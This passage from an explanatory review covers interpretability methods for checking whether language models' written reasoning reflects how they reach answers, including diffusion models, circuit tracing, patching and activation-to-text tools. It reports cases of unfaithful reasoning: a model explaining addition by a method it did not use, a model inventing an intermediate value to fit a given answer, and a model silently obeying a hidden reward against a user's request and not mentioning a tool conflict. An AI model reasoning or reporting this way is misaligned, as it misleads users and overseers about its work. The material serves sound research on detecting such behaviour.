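These cases come from a handful of prompts that the researchers picked because they were interesting. Asaria and colleagues measured the order more systematically, over 600 generations of six kinds of text. For each position, they noted when the sampler first accepted a token there. They then compared every pair of positions, using a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

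τ = (C − D) / √(n(n − t))

C is the number of pairs in which the sampler accepted the earlier position first, D the number in which it accepted the later one first, t the number in which it accepted both at the same time, and n the total. Strict left-to-right order gives 1, and no relation between order and position gives 0.

Suppose the sampler accepts positions 1, 2 and 4 together and then position 3. Of the six pairs, three are ties, two are in the usual order (1 before 3, and 2 before 3), and one is reversed (4 before 3). So τ = (2 − 1) / √(6 × 3), or about 0.24.

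| Kind of text | τ | Tokens accepted at a time | Pairs accepted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Open-ended answers | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Completing a piece of code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| JSON, a format for structured data | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma therefore tends to work from left to right, but only loosely. For comparison, a process that fills in 16 tokens at a time in strict order would score between 0.94 and 0.96 on the longer texts. It would score 0.41 on the short factual answers, so the comparison isn't informative there. DiffusionGemma fills in JSON with almost no left-to-right order, presumably because the format fixes much of the text in advance.

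The order looks more regular when tokens are grouped into larger blocks. When Asaria and colleagues compared blocks of tokens in the mathematics answers, τ rose from 0.59 for blocks of 4 tokens to 0.91 for blocks of 64. Readers can therefore often tell roughly which part of an argument came first from its position on the page. But they usually can't tell whether the model reached a result before the equation that leads to it, because the two are likely to be only a few tokens apart.

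Recording the order of acceptance doesn't fully solve this either. In the mathematics answers, the sampler accepted about 25 tokens at a time, so more than a quarter of pairs have no order to record. The measure also records when the sampler first accepted any token at a position, and that token may not be the one in the finished text. A position can also influence others before the sampler accepts anything there, because the self-conditioning vector already contains the model's guesses about it.

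The August follow-up examined whether the order in which tokens settle follows the logic of the task. It compared science questions, poems, and a task in which the model had to set out its reasoning backwards. Tokens tended to settle in the logical direction, with some bias towards left to right. That bias is unsurprising because Google DeepMind built the model from an autoregressive one. A diffusion model trained from scratch might not share it.

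### Reasoning written after the answer

If the model can fill in a canvas in any order, it can settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. Autoregressive models do something similar when, as Cox and colleagues found, their activations already predict the answer before the chain of thought begins. Engels and colleagues expect this behaviour to be easier to study in diffusion models. They argue that if the answer settles in one step and the explanation takes many more, the model probably reached the answer through shallower reasoning than it describes.

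The authors of the August follow-up tested this on DiffusionGemma. They used four kinds of problem: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic, and problems in which the model has to compute something and then transform the result. For each problem they measured three things:

- **Difficulty.** Three language models rated the problem after seeing only the question and the correct answer.
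- **Commitment time.** This is the denoising step after which the tokens of the answer stopped changing, taking the median of five runs.
- **Dependence on the reasoning.** The researchers replaced part of the chain of thought with random tokens, held those tokens in place at every step, and counted how often the answer changed.

Holding the text in place might itself disturb the model, so the control runs held the model's own unaltered reasoning in place.

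The three measures rose together. The answer tended to settle early on easy problems and stay the same without the reasoning, while on harder problems it settled later and was more likely to change. The researchers also compared how quickly the model's uncertainty fell in the reasoning and answer parts of the canvas. The model became certain of the answer first when the answer didn't depend much on the reasoning; otherwise, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled.

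This last comparison is the most useful because commitment time alone could mislead. When a problem is hard, everything on the canvas may take longer to settle, including an answer that does not depend on the reasoning. Comparing the answer with the reasoning in the same run largely controls for this.

The pattern is much the same as in autoregressive models, where reasoning changes the answer mainly on problems that need it. For easy problems, the text below the answer may be little more than the kind of explanation the model has learned to provide. The evidence is still limited to correlations over a small set of short problems.

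An answer that stays the same when researchers replace the written reasoning with random tokens may still depend on reasoning. Because the model learned in training to replace random tokens, it may still predict the missing steps internally at those positions, and the vectors could pass those predictions on. Some evidence that undecided positions can help comes from other diffusion models. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) varied how many of these positions took part in each prediction. Including more of them consistently improved sample quality but slowed generation, and the paper attributes much of the models' strength in reasoning to them.

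Masked diffusion models are more prone to early answers because they usually don't change a position once they have filled it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) calls a response answer-first if the model fills in the answer before the median token of the reasoning displayed above it. Any reasoning filled in after the answer is backfill. A reader can't tell whether a response is answer-first, because the answer appears at the end either way.

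The study compared three open models. On competition mathematics, two versions of LLaDA filled in most of their reasoning after the answer when the canvas was short, while Dream-7B usually filled in the reasoning first. On grade-school problems, an instruction to reason explicitly made answer-first responses more common, which is a problem for anyone who gives that instruction to get a considered answer.

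In another test, the researchers reserved one position for the answer to a four-option question. All three models filled it very early. Their accuracy was higher when the answer was delayed than when a reasoning token was delayed by the same amount. So the reasoning could improve the answer if it was generated first, but these models didn't reliably generate it first. DiffusionGemma can revise an early answer, so answering too early should hurt its accuracy less, unless the early answer becomes fixed.

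A standard way to test whether an autoregressive model uses its reasoning is to insert a mistake and see whether the answer follows from it. *Fast & Faithful* (Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde) explains why the result is harder to interpret in a diffusion model. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have overwritten the mistake in a later step and used the corrected version. The follow-up holds the random tokens in place, which prevents the overwriting but does not address the predictions in the vectors.

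*Fast & Faithful* reports results only for LLaDA-8B and a faster version that reuses some computation between steps. It doesn't include the comparison with an autoregressive model promised in its introduction, so it doesn't show which kind of model is more faithful. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer to a grade-school mathematics problem would be correct. For the original model, the probes' accuracy averaged 63.9% over the first half of the 64 steps and 73.0% over the second half, and was 83.5% at the last step.

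Aggarwal and colleagues take this to mean that information about correctness emerges early. They compare the probes with a 50% chance level, but LLaDA-8B got only 39.7% of the problems right. If the probes' test questions had the same mix, a probe that always predicted failure would have been right about 60% of the time, and the early result would be barely better than that. The rise to 83.5% is more convincing, but a probe can predict failure by recognising a hard question, even if the model has not yet chosen an answer. Their probes for the numerical answer failed at every step. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and leave tests that alter the intermediate states for future work.

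### What a record of the steps adds

An autoregressive transcript shows only the order in which the model wrote the text, which may not be the order in which it computed the answer. DiffusionGemma predicts every position at every step, including the position of the answer. Saving these predictions lets a reader see the 9 become an 8, the length settle before the words, and the 3 turn into "Gold". Engels and colleagues point out that the order of the predictions remains visible even if future diffusion models write in a much less natural order, and that it gives some insight into how the model assembles its answer.

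The order in which parts of a response settle during denoising can rule out some explanations of how the model reached its answer. If the answer settles at step 2 and the working appears at step 9, the finished working can't have produced the answer. When an autoregressive response puts the working first, a reader would have no reason to suspect that it hadn't produced the answer.

If the working settles before the answer, the answer may depend on it, but the model may also have computed the answer separately and taken longer to assign it high confidence. Asaria and colleagues found that the confidence at which tokens settle helped to predict whether answers were correct in mathematics, but not on factual questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time in mathematics and 47% of the time on factual questions, which is no better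 than chance.

Users who receive only the finished canvas can learn less about the model's reasoning from the order of the text than they could from an autoregressive transcript. A record of the model's predictions at each step could make up for this, but only if the developer keeps it and gives it to whoever checks the model.

### Whether algorithmic transparency is preserved

Google DeepMind's technical report on DiffusionGemma briefly discusses interpretability. It says the self-conditioning vectors map robustly to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency", and cites Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues as evidence.

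In the audit, cutting each vector down to a few tokens didn't lower the model's benchmark scores, which supports the claim about readable tokens. But that is evidence of *variable* transparency. Engels and colleagues state in their abstract that *algorithmic* transparency is harder to achieve for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones, which is nearly the opposite of the view the report cites them for. Asaria and colleagues didn't test the vectors. They found an order that is only partly left to right, which if anything makes the procedure harder to reconstruct.

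In the remark, the term may loosely mean that the vectors don't contain a long hidden calculation between one readable state and the next, which would be a fair summary of the audit. But in the squares case, people can read the states before and after the answer changes and still not know how the model counted. The audit's wording is the better guide because the audit introduced the distinction and tested the model against it.

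The audit doesn't measure how much algorithmic transparency the model loses. Engels and colleagues used benchmarks to measure how readable the vectors are, but they base their claim of a loss on the model's design and a few striking examples. They also say that, with some effort, they could understand many of the procedures they found. The first open question they list is how often DiffusionGemma reasons in these ways and what prompts it to do so.

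## Recovering the process from inside the model

Researchers have traced some calculations step by step through a model's activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Adding 36 and 59

The model used two paths at once within a single forward pass. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

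The estimate can be rough, because any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but the circuit they found doesn't carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process.

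That explanation came after the answer and couldn't have affected it, but in another of their cases the reasoning comes first. The model was given a target answer to reach by the end of its chain of thought, and it worked backwards, making up a value for an intermediate step that would lead to that answer. A reader would assume the model used this value to get the answer, when it had chosen the value to fit the target.

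### How to trace a circuit

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's feedforward layers. It has 30 million units, called features, and only about a hundred are active at any one token. Many of the 30 million respond to something people can name.

To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts in which it was active. For addition, they also charted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 shows up as a grid of dots.

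They then drew an attribution graph, which links each feature to the earlier features that influenced it. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is how strongly its activity feeds into t. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see where that input came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm removes the weak ones, typically cutting the number of features tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of features usually remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

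There is a mathematical reason why the circuit contains a table for 6 + 9. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and should respond whenever they add up to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and therefore

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that adds a separate contribution from each number, and responds when the total is positive, can't detect only sums of 5. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't make 5. Detecting a sum therefore takes an extra stage, with features for particular combinations of numbers.

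### Testing the circuit

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers returned to the real model and set groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the last-digit path shut down, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. It would get 98 by looking up 9 + 9 instead. But when they suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 it would get by looking up 6 + 6. The interventions support the division into two paths better than they support any explanation of the exact digits.

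A list of academic references provided a stronger test. The 6 + 9 feature was also active there, when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with the 9 + 9 feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who knew the circuit only from ordinary sums could have predicted that change.

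Much of the process is still unexplained. The graph takes the model's attention as given, so it shows that information moved from one position to another but not why. It doesn't show how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition. It also contains uninterpretable error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the model could be carrying a digit somewhere undetected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

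A model may also use more than one procedure at once to reach an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. Swapping in the features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the Dallas features also promoted Austin directly, so the model both reasoned in two steps and took a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms like these in almost every prompt they examined.

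A trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours. Each graph explains one token, so reading the graphs for a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

### Following a result across many tokens

Activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another, can cover more tokens but in less detail. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, applied it along whole chains of thought that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote for simple arithmetic word problems. In one run, a worked example prompted the model to reason first, while in the other it answered immediately. Both runs used the phrase "The answer is", which marked where the number would come.

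The researchers took the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) at one token of the reasoning and copied it into the immediate-answer run at the position after that phrase. They repeated this for every head and every token, measuring how much of the gap between the two runs each copy closed. Their score was much the same as the one Li and colleagues used in their study of expert opinions. They also compared the full sets of token probabilities.

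No single head made a meaningful difference, but when the researchers combined the most influential heads for different kinds of word, such as verbs and numbers, the output moved towards that of the run with reasoning. Random activations didn't have this effect. Activations from a different problem had it only weakly, so some of what the heads carry can't be the result of the particular calculation and may be more general, such as a tendency to write a number. Some of the remaining effect could come from copying the answer, which often appears in the later tokens of a chain of thought. The experiment locates heads that carry useful information from the reasoning to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model calculated it.

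Other studies work with features, usually from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

loss = reconstruction error + λ Σ |h(i)|

Here h(i) is the activity of feature i, and the second term penalises using many features at once. A transcoder approximates how a layer transforms its input, while a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activation at one point. The autoencoder makes that state easier to read, but finding out what the state causes requires an intervention.

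In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied two models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. They moved features from a run with step-by-step examples in the prompt into a run without them. This made the correct answer more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful, but the experiment does not establish this. They took the activations from one early layer at the last token of the input, so they measured the effect of the prompt, and only one of the two prompts included worked examples.

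*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked for features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons first. Removing only these shared features had almost the same effect on the reasoning run as removing every feature active in it. The paper takes this as evidence that the shared features contribute causally to reasoning. Since the features found only in the reasoning run added little effect, the model may be doing much the same computation whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

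*DLM-Scope* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models that fill in partly hidden text. The features were interpretable and corresponded to things like topics, languages and styles. Strengthening or weakening them during denoising often steered the output more effectively than the same method does in autoregressive models. In early layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them sometimes improved the model's predictions, whereas in autoregressive models this usually makes them worse. The features also helped compare different orders for filling in the text. These results give researchers readable states and a way to influence the output, but *DLM-Scope* doesn't trace how a feature at one denoising step produces another at the next. The same information was missing when DiffusionGemma changed its answer from nine squares to eight.

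### When the test changes the mechanism

All of these interventions assume that the model keeps using the same procedure after researchers alter something. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found a case where the procedure changes.

Researchers at Brown University had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the working goes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the next result changed to match. Across five kinds of step, it matched only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time.

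When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit introduced a mistake, it openly corrected the mistake in 44 of 60 cases and carried it through to the end in only two. In the other 14, it reached the right answer another way, for example by rewriting a mistaken 500 as 500 − 325 so that it still came to 175. These results count against the usual conclusion that the model mostly ignores its working.

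Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detected the edit and stopped attending to the altered number. They tested this on the second addition, which gives 541, by replacing the model's attention patterns with ones recorded from other problems.

| Attention during the edited step | Result matched the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from problems with an edit | 14.7% |
| Copied from problems without an edit | 73.3% |

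The same step looks mostly unused in the first row and mostly used in the last. The second row shows that copying attention patterns doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The last row is probably closer to an ordinary run, although it is also artificial because it combines normal attention with an altered number.

This is the same problem as in nostalgebraist's thought experiment about the language spoken in Paris, but measured in a real model. Interventions can also make a step look more important than it is by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Anthropic's team held attention fixed during its addition experiments, which prevented this kind of rerouting but also meant the experiments couldn't detect it.

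The Brown study covers one easy task, and the frozen-attention result is for a single step. A few other steps behaved similarly, though the effect was weaker in most of them.

### Turning activations into words

Circuit analysis and activation patching require a researcher to decide what to look for. Translating an activation into words and reading them is quicker. The main methods for doing this differ in what they need and what they produce.

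| Method | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | None | Ranked tokens |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | None, but it averages over 1,000 prompts | Ranked tokens |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Questions with known answers | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | Describing activations so that a second model can rebuild them | A short description |

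The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer. This assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but less so towards the beginning, where the resulting tokens are often meaningless.

The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over many texts to get a matrix J(ℓ), and then applied the output layer W:

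lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

If J(ℓ) is the identity, this is the logit lens. The top-ranked tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one particular text.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text, so the lens revealed an intermediate result and an answer that a reader could not have seen there.

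Researchers tested whether lens readings reflect what causes the model's answer by asking the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new item among the five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split the model's full internal representation of each concept into the part that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials, although it made up just 6–7% of the variation, while swapping the remainder worked in only 5%. The lens therefore seems to find what the model can report, but it leaves out most of what an activation contains. It also handles only single-token concepts. No token means "near 92" or "ends in 5", so on 36 + 59 the lens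 might well show "95" without revealing either of the paths that led to it.

The August 2026 follow-up on DiffusionGemma fitted Jacobian lenses to that model and to Gemma 4, then tried each lens on both models. The lenses largely transferred, as measured by how often an expected intermediate result appeared among the top 20 tokens. Simple classifiers for 56 concepts also largely transferred, even though the two models' activations became less alike in later layers. These results add to the evidence, from cutting down the self-conditioning vectors, that DiffusionGemma's states are readable. In one case, the lens showed a number at an earlier position than the one where it was written, which is possible because attention on the canvas runs in both directions. The follow-up cautions that the transfer may depend on DiffusionGemma having started as an autoregressive model.

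An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activations, such as a system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, found that an oracle answers better if it first learns to reconstruct that text.

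*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) identifies the need for known answers as the main weakness of this approach. Nobody knows for certain why a model chose a word, so on that question an oracle has to generalise from easier questions with known answers. It could also do well without detecting the model's actual reason. If an activation contains enough of the prompt, the oracle can guess a sensible motive from it, as a person reading the transcript would.

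Their own method doesn't need an answer key. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The score is the share of variation that survives the round trip:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

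Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions capture causes of the model's behavior, the researchers edited them and turned the edits back into activations. In one experiment, the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. The model never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't tell the model to choose odd numbers, so it seems to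 have changed something that the choice depended on. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a couplet, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, sometimes quoting sentences that were never there, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The researchers could check claims about the text, but there is no equivalent check for claims about what the model was planning.

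The reward doesn't require the description to make sense, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports less reassuring results. When autoencoders started with implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs, reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started with plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. If this holds for larger models, the readability comes mostly from the initial training on summaries, and the reward may gradually reduce it.

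### Models that reason in vectors

Models such as CODI pass vectors rather than tokens from one reasoning step to the next. A method based on the logit lens recovered only part of what these models compute.

The newer methods would also face difficulties. A Jacobian lens finds what an activation disposes the model to output, but CODI doesn't need to store a result in a form it could output. A natural language autoencoder learns its first descriptions from summaries of the preceding text, and during CODI's reasoning the only preceding text is the question. The autoencoder might therefore describe the problem fluently but include nothing about the solution.

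Patching works even if no one can read the vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each vector as a variable in a causal chain. It replaces one vector, lets the later computation run as usual, and records the effect on the answer to learn whether individual steps are necessary or sufficient.

A well-chosen replacement vector could reveal a lot about a model's reasoning. Suppose a model solves (2 + 6) × 3 and (3 + 4) × 5, and someone copies the vector from its first reasoning step on the first problem into the second problem.

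| What the model takes from the copied vector | Answer to (3 + 4) × 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| The result of the sum in brackets, 8 | 40 |
| The finished answer to the first problem | 24 |

An answer of 40 would be good evidence that the vector holds the sum and that the next step multiplies it, even if no lens could translate the vector. If both problems had ended in "× 5", the second and third rows would have given the same answer. An answer of 40 still wouldn't show how the model added 2 and 6. Showing that would take a circuit like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

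### Investigating one puzzling answer

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how these methods can work together. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The researchers read the transcript and traced the computation. The other steps below are suggestions.

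Reading the chain of thought comes first because it takes little effort and shows what needs explaining. Here the text fits at least two explanations. The model may have worked out 491 before it called the tool and kept that answer, or it may have seen 492, redone the calculation, and corrected the number without writing the correction down.

Resampling from points before and after the tool's reply would show how often the model reports 491. If it usually reports 492, the slip in the transcript is rare, and tracing it in detail would reveal little about the model's normal behaviour.

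The next step is to change one thing at a time. If the tool returned 487 and the model still reported 491, the answer would not depend on the exact number from the tool. Changing the problem while keeping the tool's reply at 492 would show whether the answer follows the problem. Both explanations predict that the answer would follow the problem, so these edits can't distinguish between them. It would also help to repeat the test with attention held fixed, because the model may notice an edit and respond to it.

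Tracing can separate the two explanations. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to it. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's reply. The autoencoder's descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers think this means the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. This interpretation is less certain than the rest because the graph doesn't test it.

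The last step is to use the explanation to predict the result of a case that nobody has run yet. If the model rejects a tool's result because it has already computed a different answer, it should accept the tool's result when the problem is too long to solve while reading the question. For example, given a product of two very large numbers and a tool result that is off by one, it should report the tool's number. If it rejects that number too, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well it fits the original transcript.
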